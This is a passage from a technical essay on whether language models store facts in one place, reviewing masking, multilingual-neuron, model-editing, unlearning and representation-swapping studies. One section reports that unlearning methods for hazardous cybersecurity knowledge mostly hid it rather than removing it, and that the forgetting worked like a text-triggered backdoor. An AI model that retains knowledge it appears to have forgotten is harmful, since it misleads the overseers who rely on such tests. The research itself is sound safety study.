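Here y is the log-probability of the right answer, μ is the overall average, α and β are the separate effects of fact and format, γ is the interaction, and ε is the variation between phrasings. If a single store served every format, γ would be zero. It was nonzero at every checkpoint, and the interaction grew during training.

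| Share of the variation due to | Early in training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 3 percent | 35 percent |
| Format | 84 percent | 3 percent |
| Interaction | 4 percent | 23 percent |
| Phrasing | 9 percent | 39 percent |

An interaction can also arise without separate stores. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in both formats for a fact it knows. For a fact it doesn't know, the probability might be 0.001 on an open question but 0.25 with four options, because the model can guess. The format then matters only for the unknown fact. Correcting for guessing removes this problem; without the correction, the interaction was 41 percent. But log-probabilities also have a ceiling at zero. Well-known facts bunch together near it in every format while weaker ones spread out, and no correction for guessing removes this effect.

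The interaction is therefore evidence against the simplest single store, but the 23 percent figure does not measure how much knowledge is separate. Phrasing accounts for even more of the variation, but this would be weak evidence that the model has a different store for each phrasing.

### Searching for separate components

To find out which components each format uses, Elhelo and colleagues trained masks, which are sets of on-off switches with one switch for every MLP neuron and attention head. Training adjusts the switches to select as few components as possible that are still necessary, sufficient and specific. Components are specific if ablating them or restoring their activations does not affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The training loss includes a penalty for each of these goals. The researchers trained one mask per format for each of 437 facts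 across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using only facts that the model knew well in every format. Once a mask had selected a component, later masks for the same fact could not use it.

On questions about countries' official languages, ablating a mask's components in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on the intended fact and format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost when placeholders replaced the country's name. A figure above 100 means the model did slightly better than on the original prompt. Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern, with losses of 10 to 93 percent on the intended fact and format and at most 2 percent elsewhere. In one clear exception, restoring the components for filling in a blank also recovered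 45 percent of the accuracy on open questions.

The masks neither harmed every question format nor harmed open questions about every country. If the model had a single store for the official language of France and a general reading mechanism for each format, ablating the store would have the first effect, and ablating the mechanism for open questions would have the second.

But the search was strongly biased against selecting a shared store. Suppose neuron S supplies "French" as the official language of France, one group of later neurons passes it on for open questions about France, and another group passes it on for multiple-choice questions. Because ablating S harms both formats, the search would exclude S and select the two later groups. Each group would pass all the tests: answers in its own format depend on it, its activations carry the answer, and answers in the other format don't depend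 on it.

Elhelo and colleagues reply that a mechanism that reads only one fact in one format already encodes that fact, so their conclusion is the same whether it is called a store or a reader. That is reasonable if the question is whether formats use different components. But the distinction matters for the claim about France, because S would still be a hub.

### Looking for a shared core

The researchers also retrained the masks without the rule against reusing components. They measured overlap as the number of components in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For two formats of the same fact, the average overlap between neurons was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random selections from the same layers. If each mask contained 100 neurons, about ten would be in both, compared with about one by chance.

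So there is some overlap, probably more than these numbers show, because the specificity penalty still made the search less likely to select shared neurons. A second measure, which they call entanglement, averages three shortcomings of a mask: how much of the intended fact survives, how much other facts change, and how much other formats change. A perfectly separate mask scores 0. The average was 0.11 for formats where the model produces the answer and 0.21 for formats where it chooses or judges one, so the search separated the second group less cleanly.

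A researcher looking for a hub should reverse the original search's incentive by requiring one mask to destroy the facts about France in every format at once while leaving facts about Japan intact, and then find the size of the smallest mask that can do this. As a control for the original search, the researcher could divide the phrasings of open questions into two arbitrary groups and train a separate mask for each. If these two masks were as separate as those for open questions and multiple choice, the separation would reflect the flexibility of the search more than a difference between formats. Elhelo and colleagues tested on new phrasings, which shows that a mask works beyond its training prompts, but many different masks might work equally well.

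In their last experiment, which doesn't require the masks to be unique, they let the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). They tested Gemma-2-9B on questions about which country a landmark is in, ablating the components for either the question's own format or one of the other formats.

| Components ablated | Loss when answering directly | Loss with written reasoning |
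|---|---|---|
| Those for the same format | 20 to 72 percent | 12 to 30 percent |
| Those for another format, worst case | at most 8 percent | 11 to 31 percent |

Written reasoning recovers much of what the first ablation removes, so the fact must still be available elsewhere in the model. But ablating the components for other formats does more damage when the model reasons in writing. This makes sense if the model states the fact as an ordinary sentence while reasoning and then reads the answer from its own text. Some of the extra damage may be due to length, because an ablation has more chances to do harm over 200 tokens of reasoning than over a short answer.

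If a single neuron held what the model knows about France, the model could not make up for losing that neuron by writing out its reasoning. The components in these masks are not hubs. Something upstream of them could still be one, because the search was designed to exclude upstream components.

### Neurons that matter in two languages

A second test is whether the same store serves different languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron often responds to a name written in several scripts, and many models represent translations similarly in their middle layers. Neither result shows that the model retrieves facts from one place.

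In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that store facts independently of language. They used integrated gradients to list the neurons important for a fact in English and again in Chinese, and kept those on both lists. In the two older multilingual models they studied, most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers.

They then suppressed or strengthened the neurons and divided the change in the intended fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's. The table shows the sum of the two ratios, so a higher score means a more selective effect.

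| Neurons changed | m-BERT, English | m-GPT, English | m-BERT, Chinese | m-GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Those for the other language only | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Those for each language in turn | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons store knowledge independently of language. The Chinese results fit that conclusion, but in English, changing each language's neurons in turn worked better than changing the shared ones. The unrelated fact was always of a different type, such as a person's birthplace instead of a capital, so a neuron that supports capitals in general would look specific to the capital of France. The score is a ratio, so a small effect on the intended fact can score highly if the effect on the unrelated fact is even smaller.

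They also found pairs of neurons where the model could lose either one but not both. Such pairs existed in models trained on one language, so they can't simply be one copy per language. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues describe sets of neurons that store the same fact but also help store different ones. Some of the format-specific components might be overlapping copies of this kind.

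von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, used a much better control. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on English and one other language, and chose facts that a model knew in both languages and whose answers are spelled differently, which excludes "Paris" in English and French. For each fact, they found the 100 most important neurons in each language. They then ablated each set and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell in one of the languages, called the target:

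transfer rate = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

d_own is the drop from ablating the neurons found in the target language, and d_cross is the drop from ablating those found in the other language. The two b terms are baselines, the drops from ablating neurons found for a different fact. If d_own is 10, d_cross is 7 and both baselines are 5, the transfer rate is (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. Without subtracting the baselines, it would be 0.7.

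The baselines were large. Ablating the neurons for a different fact lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 3 to 7, which divides its probability by between 20 and 1,100. Ablating 100 random neurons lowered the log-probability by less than 0.02. Many of the neurons that integrated gradients selects must therefore support the recall of facts in general, and a control using only random neurons would not have shown this.

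The rates suggest partial sharing, but they depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. With a tokenizer built for 419 languages, the rate was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With tokenizers that gave the second language more of the vocabulary, the rates rose to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33, while Chinese showed little systematic improvement. A higher rate doesn't always mean that more is shared. The German rate rose because the damage from German's own neurons fell faster than the damage from the other language's neurons.

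Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found more striking signs of sharing, but for concepts such as "earthquake" and "joy" rather than facts. By the end of training, about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in BLOOM-560M were the same in any two languages. When they activated the neurons found with Spanish text, the model wrote mostly in Spanish early in training, but late in training it wrote about the concept mostly in English. A model could share neurons for "capital" and "France" and still store the fact that Paris is the capital of France separately for each language.

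### Teaching a fact in only one language

Researchers can also control which language a model learns a fact from. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. For one version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts, such as Albert Einstein. If English and Persian shared a store, the model should still be able to use in Persian what it had learned about Einstein in English.

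Each fact's Persian question had five similar options, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table separates facts the model got right in English from those it got wrong.

| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, if right in English | Correct in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 percent | 24.1 percent |
| Everything | 59.7 percent | 32.1 percent |
| Random sentences removed | 61.6 percent | 30.1 percent |
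| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9 percent | 30.1 percent |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 39.9 percent | 24.4 percent |

In the last row, knowing a fact in English raises accuracy in Persian by 15.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the model that had never trained on Persian. Some knowledge therefore carries over from English to Persian, but most does not. The fourth row shows a possible problem for similar experiments, because the model could apparently still learn a fact from a document that never stated it in one sentence.

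The missing knowledge might still be in a shared store that the model can't access from the Persian question. After the strictest removal, the model has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script, so it may not recognise who the question is about. Oji and colleagues tried to fix this by putting the names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further. They suggest that the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy.

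Other work also points to problems of access. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that asking a question in several languages recovers answers that ordinary prompting misses. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) compared about 80 models in 13 languages, using the same logic as the interaction test. They estimated how much better a model does in the local language than in English on questions about local culture, then subtracted the same difference for questions with no cultural content. For French, the averages were +0.42 and −0.37 on their scale of ability, so French had an advantage of 0.79 on French culture after they allowed for the models' weaker general ability in the language. The advantage was positive in 98 percent of combinations of model and language. This suggests that knowledge of French culture is easier to reach in French,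 but a test of answers alone can't show whether the model stores it separately.

### Comparing languages that succeed with languages that fail

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, turned such failures into a way of finding components. They studied two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. The method has four steps:

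1. Ask a difficult factual question in 12 to 42 languages and separate the languages in which the model answers correctly from those in which it doesn't.
2. Measure how much weight each expert gets in each language, averaged over all tokens, and subtract that expert's usual weight for the language.
3. Select up to 25 experts that get clearly more weight when the answer is right, leaving out the first and last layers and any expert that is prominent for many questions.
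4. Switch off the selected experts and ask the question again in every language.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Experts switched off per question, on average | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0 percent | 35.5 percent |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0 percent | 4.4 percent |
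| Questions lost in every language | 69 of 381 | 38 of 325 |

Switching off about 0.3 percent of the experts therefore removes a third to a half of the right answers, and the effect is mostly specific to the question. But neither control matches the selected experts for activity. A stricter control would use experts that are just as active on the same question but no more active when the answer is right. Selecting experts using half of the languages and testing them on the other half would also show directly whether the languages share them.

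Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that knowledge in these models is dispersed and redundant. Most of the experts they found for a question were unique to that question, and the experts were spread over many layers. More than half of the right answers stayed right, and 3 to 4 percent of wrong answers became right, which suggests that models can reach an answer by another route. Making the router favour the selected experts didn't help in languages where the model had failed, so the experts may be necessary but not sufficient. The researchers also acknowledge that an expert could support a step in retrieval without storing the fact.

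Twenty experts are also much larger than one node. Each expert in GLM-4.5-Air has about 17 million parameters, so the average selection contains roughly 350 million.

The method can't be used on the capital of France if a model names it correctly in every language, because there are no failures to compare. It also worked much less well on facts that a model answered correctly in more than 80 percent of languages, perhaps because the model stores them more robustly. Lesser-known facts about France would be better test cases. Suppose a model can name the French capital in both French and Korean but can name a regional cheese only in French. If a single neuron responds the same way to "France" in all four questions, it can't be the reason that only the Korean question about cheese fails. At least one other component must affect which facts the model can recall in each language.

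## Changing a fact at the candidate location

If one component stores the link from France to Paris, changing Paris to Lyon in that component should change every answer that depends on the link, in any wording, question format or language, and leave all other answers unchanged.

### A rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 2022 with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one MLP block as a lookup table. The key is the list of the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that the block then adds to the residual stream. If the columns of a matrix W are the neurons' writing vectors, the value for a key k is Wk. An edit has three steps:

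1. Find the subject's key, k, by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. Search for a new value, v, that makes the model give the new answer. The search includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "France is a", so that France remains a country.
3. Change W so that k now produces v, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

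The formula for the third step is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C records how active the neurons are in a sample of Wikipedia text, and which ones are active together. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row, so it changes every writing vector by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to work out which layer someone has edited.

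Suppose a block has two neurons, A and B, and we track only two numbers in its output: how strongly it favours "Paris" and how strongly it favours "Lyon". Both neurons have an activation of 1 on "France", so its key is (1, 1). Belgium activates only B, so its key is (0, 1). The researcher wants to change what the block adds for France from (6, 0) to (0, 6).

| | A's writing vector | B's writing vector | Added for France | Added for Belgium |
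|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Smallest change to the weights | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 6) | (−3, 3) |
| Change that allows for B's other uses | (1, 5) | (−1, 1) | (0, 6) | (−1, 1) |

The smallest change treats the two neurons alike, so Belgium gets half of the change meant for France. The last row assumes that B's average squared activation in ordinary text is five times A's, and that the two neurons are active independently. C then penalizes changes to B more heavily, so Belgium gets only a sixth.

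Before the edit, only neuron A supplied "Paris", but the edit changes both neurons. In GPT-2 XL, each MLP block has 6,400 neurons, and each neuron's writing vector has 1,600 weights, so one edit can alter about 10 million weights. Even a perfect ROME edit is therefore evidence about a layer at most, and can't show that a single neuron holds the fact.

Meng and colleagues tested several methods on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine". The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original. It also shows how often the original answer remained more probable for "neighbours", other subjects for which that answer is true.

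| Method | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Original answer preferred, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 percent | 24.7 percent | 78.1 percent |
| ROME | 100 percent | 96.4 percent | 75.4 percent |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100 percent | 87.9 percent | 40.4 percent |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 percent | 28.0 percent | 72.9 percent |

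The method in the last row comes closest to testing individual neurons. It changes the writing vectors of neurons that Dai and colleagues' search selects for a fact, and it does little better than making no edit.

ROME's success on paraphrases is weak evidence that the edited block stored the old fact. The paraphrases keep the subject's name, and ROME takes its key from the last token of that name. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, "France" has the same activations in "France's capital is" and "France has its seat of government in". The edited block therefore adds the new value in both cases, whether or not it stored the old fact. The new answer's average lead was also smaller on paraphrases, at 63 percentage points compared with 98 on the edited prompt.

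### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and positions. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best around layer 18, close to layer 15, where causal tracing had found its largest effect. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts. But both results are averages over many facts, and the averages can be close even when tracing and editing favour different layers for each fact. If tracing finds the largest effect at layer 3 for one fact and layer 17 for another, the average is layer 10, where an edit might work well for both.

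Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew, and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Lyon" from 2 to 99 percent, the rewrite score is 0.97/0.98, or 0.99. For each fact and layer, they also restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers during causal tracing and measured how much of the original answer's lost probability came back. Then they calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each measure could explain.

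| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7 percent |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6 percent |
| Both | 94.8 percent |

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Tracing also located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range where ROME and similar methods usually edit successfully.

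ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7 percent probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. But they found similar results with other measures of success, including paraphrases and neighbours, and with methods whose results varied more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

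Two of the five kinds of edit weakened or strengthened the true answer, and these are where we would most expect the fact's location to matter. Tracing was most useful for the edit that trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which imitates the tracing experiment. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

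Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. Suppose layers 5 to 7 together add 6 logits to "Paris", and an edit makes layer 15 add 12 to "Lyon". The model now answers "Lyon", but layers 5 to 7 still contain the link to Paris. Yao and colleagues observed part of this mechanism in GPT-2, where ROME's new information enters mainly at the edited layer and attention heads then carry it to the last position. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They also note a difficulty for this explanation, since later layers need the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters.

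They also argue that tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact, while editing shows which weights a researcher can change to alter the answer. On this view, a researcher can change the answer without knowing where the information came from, so a successful edit can't confirm the tracing results, though they may be right.

Some researchers now skip the search for a location. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software package's default layer without causal tracing. This is reasonable if the only goal is to change the output.

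Suppose changing the candidate neuron's writing vector produces "Lyon". To test the France claim, the researcher would then need to search equally hard for a successful change of the same size in, say, 100 other neurons that are about as active on "France". If many of those edits also work, the first success is almost no evidence of where the model stores the fact.

### How far an edit spreads

An edit at almost any location in the model can change the answer to the prompt it targets, so its effect on other questions is more informative. Niu, Liu and colleagues discuss several such tests in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). One, from an earlier evaluation, checks whether the model also updates facts implied by the edit. If an edit changes where the computer scientist Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should name Boston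 instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Editing methods passed about 90 percent of tests with paraphrases but only about 50 percent of tests of implied facts.

That gap is weak evidence against a single store for the edited fact. The model may have learned separately that Humphrey studied in Dublin, in which case changing his university needn't change the city. It may also look up Harvard's location in layers before the edited one, too early to use the new information.

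Niu and colleagues added two tests that stay closer to the edited fact. The first reverses the question. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, it did so when asked directly, but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The second test uses synonyms. After an edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the editing method ROME succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of direct prompts and did much worse on both new tests.

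The formula for the edit helps explain this pattern. The fraction of the change that reaches another key, k′, is

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The same calculation gave one sixth for Belgium. If the model had turned "toothache" and "tooth pain" into nearly the same key by the edited layer, the fraction would be close to 1 and the edit should affect both phrases. Its failure to do so suggests that the two phrases still have different keys at that layer, so the layer doesn't look up both through one shared entry.

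For the reversed question, the relevant name is "Rome" or "Ottawa", whose key should have little in common with the key for "Canada". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and conclude that the model stores the two directions separately. A neuron could still be the only source for questions that start from France, but a claim that it holds everything the model knows about France must also cover "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

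The same reasoning applies to question formats. If an open question and a multiple-choice question both begin with "France", the edited block adds the same new value in each. If the model then answers "Lyon" only to the open question, it must rely on something else for multiple choice. This outcome is likely, because Elhelo and colleagues found evidence of separate components for different formats. Researchers have also often found that deleting a fact in one format fails to delete it in others.

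An edit made in English may also fail to reach Chinese because the Chinese name for France consists of different tokens. The fraction of the edit that carries over depends on how similar the two names' keys are at the edited layer. A researcher could calculate this fraction first and then ask the question in Chinese. If the keys nearly matched and the model still answered "Paris", some component outside the edited block would have to supply the Chinese answer.

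### Knowledge or patterns of wording

Niu and colleagues also asked whether the neurons these methods find hold knowledge at all. They ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT with a grammatical task, in which the model chooses "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. The search found the same neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun, and another neuron for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". By the search's own measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons were in the same top layers.

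Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely. It also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar. Editing the selected neurons also had limited influence, overturning at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices on these tasks. For facts, the success rate of such edits ranged from 1.7 to 47.9 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions.

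They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge. The grammar experiment does show that a few influential neurons can be found for grammar as well as for facts. The broader conclusion depends partly on what we mean by knowledge. A one-way link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" fails their tests of symmetry and synonyms, but a model could still depend on it entirely to answer a direct question about Canada's capital. Such a link would be a very narrow store, far from a hub.

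### When the model stops giving the answer

An edit that only removes a fact can't override it with a new one, but it can suppress the answer while leaving the fact stored in the model. Suppose "Paris" leads by 6 logits, and further training makes a late neuron subtract 10 from the logit for "Paris" whenever the text mentions France. The model no longer answers "Paris", although all the earlier components still supply it. A researcher who looked only at the answers and the changed weights might mistake the late neuron for the place where the fact was stored.

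Something similar seems to happen in unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to pick a letter. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

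Despite this result, the other nine models may still hold the knowledge, which another test might reveal. Where the forgetting did generalise, Shone and Dunlap found that it seemed to work like a backdoor, a learned response that only certain text triggers. Such a mechanism can affect one subject and not others, so it would pass a test of specificity without storing anything about the subject.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes the same problem in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten the information, but changing the questions and the prompting strategy gave different results. It is hard to tell what remains in a large model's weights, so Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, study unlearning methods in small two-layer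 networks, where they can read the stored knowledge directly.

A researcher could delete 40 facts about France and then retrain the model on 20 of them, chosen so that nobody could infer the other 20 from them. If retraining also restores the other 20, but does not teach them to a similar model that never learned them, they must have survived the deletion. The researcher could also ablate the component that the deletion changed. If the model then answers "Paris" again, that component was suppressing an answer that other components still supply, because ablating the only copy of a fact could not restore it.

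## Shared spaces and shared channels

The findings that seem most like evidence of a hub concern a format that many components share or a channel that connects them, not a single part that a researcher could remove. If every department in a company writes its memos in English, anyone can read them, but each department may still keep its own files. Likewise, a researcher who finds a common format inside a model still has to find out where the facts come from.

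### One format for many kinds of input

Wu and colleagues tested their semantic hub hypothesis on text in different languages, sums, computer code, images and sounds. For languages, they compared the residual stream at the last token of each sentence in 5,260 matching pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and subtracted the average similarity for sentences that don't match.

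The subtraction is essential. Suppose every vector in a layer is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 3 that is the same for all text, one of length 1 for the meaning and one of length 1 for the language. An English sentence and an unrelated Chinese one then have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, while a sentence and its translation have a similarity of 10/11, or 0.91. Only 0.09 of that 0.91 comes from the shared meaning.

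All four models in this test showed such a difference. Images were also represented as closer to their own captions than to other captions, and sounds as closer to their labels. "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different value. Shared wording can't explain this, but number size might, because sums with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size. The strictest control compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who did what. Swapping the two names in the notation keeps every word but makes the meaning wrong, and most of the models still represented the sentence as closer to the correct version.

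Wu and colleagues examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer as if no further layers followed. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, also represented translations similarly, but its middle layers weren't clearly closer to any one language, so a shared space doesn't have to resemble a particular language.

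These readouts could be a by-product of training that later layers don't use, so the researchers also changed the middle layers using English words. The table gives the success rate at the best strength or layer they tried.

| Input | Change | Expected result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+" | From "three" towards "two" | "2+1" instead of "3" | over 90 percent |
| Python's "range" function with one argument | From "end" towards "start" | A second argument | 67 percent |
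| Image with two colours | One colour's word replaces part of the image | The model names the new colour and the untouched one | over 80 percent |

Each image had two colours because inserting "green" might simply have made the model say "green" about everything. In another experiment, the difference between the English words "good" and "bad" made Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative about as well as the difference between the equivalent words in those languages did.

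Later layers therefore use the shared format, and English words can control what they do with input that isn't English. But most of these tests don't require the model to recall a stored fact. In the nearest exception, an audio model was given animal sounds and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the direction for a non-mammal's name made "no" more likely. That direction represents only the animal's name, so another component probably supplied the fact that the animal isn't a mammal, unless the direction itself already favoured "no".

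Similar representations also don't rule out a separate store for each language. In the invented example, the language parts are as large as the meaning parts, so later layers could use the language parts to choose between an English and a Chinese store. Von Rad and colleagues found that the neurons for two languages partly overlap, which would fit partly separate stores.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a shared space that holds intermediate results while a model works something out. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens is unreliable in earlier layers because later layers transform the vectors as well as adding to them. The Jacobian lens allows for that transformation:

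lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)), where J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, W contains the output vectors of all the tokens, and norm is the usual rescaling step. The matrix J records how a small change in h affects the final residual stream at the same position and later ones, averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts. If J is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

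The averaging matters because a direction can make a model say "spider" in one prompt by accident. The lens selects directions that generally make a word more likely, now or later. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports a small trial on Google's Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

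Each token in the vocabulary has one direction per layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the directions could combine to produce almost any vector, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the residual stream's variance, and it had recognisable content only between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model.

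The researchers then swapped individual concepts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they exchanged the residual stream's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that also require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

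Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

### Swapping France for China

Another experiment comes very close to testing the France claim. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for France's capital, main language and continent. For each question, they swapped the directions for France and China in the same way across a band of middle layers, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

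A single direction therefore affects several facts about a country, as we would expect of a hub. But as with the neuron for Barack Obama, the direction could either contain the facts or be a label that later layers use to look them up. The timing of the spider swap makes it more likely that the direction is a label, and so an access point.

The swap is also unreliable. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept's direction was weak before the swap, so the model may represent some concepts along directions that don't match a single token.

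To check that the J-space had a special role, the researchers represented intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each average into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the rest. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61 percent of the time, while swapping the rest did so 28 percent of the time. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

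A similar swap shows the limit of this influence. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped the directions for Spanish and French at the question's tokens.

| Request | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
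| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes, at an inserted French sentence | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. If the direction for Spanish had been the model's only representation of the language, the swap should have changed the continuation too. Some other representation, which the swap leaves intact, must determine which language the model writes in.

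### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active word directions at every token over a band of layers. They spared any word among the ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. Ablation over the widest band reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero, but Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently and predict most ordinary text.

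In a set of 14 tasks, scores stayed near normal on MMLU and on tasks that involved judging grammar, judging sentiment, or finding answers in a given text. Scores on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

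MMLU scores held up, although the test requires many facts, but TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, was among the tasks where scores fell sharply. If the J-space stored those facts, MMLU scores should have collapsed too. The ablation may have disrupted how the model retrieves and produces an answer when it has no options to choose from. The two formats may also rely on different components, as Elhelo and colleagues found in other models. The ablation can't separate these explanations, because it removes whichever ten directions are most active at each token, not a fixed set of components.

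A more basic reason to call the J-space a medium rather than a store is that its contents are activations, whereas the link from France to Paris has to persist in the weights when nobody is using the model. Removing those activations would therefore disrupt the model's work without erasing the knowledge in its weights.

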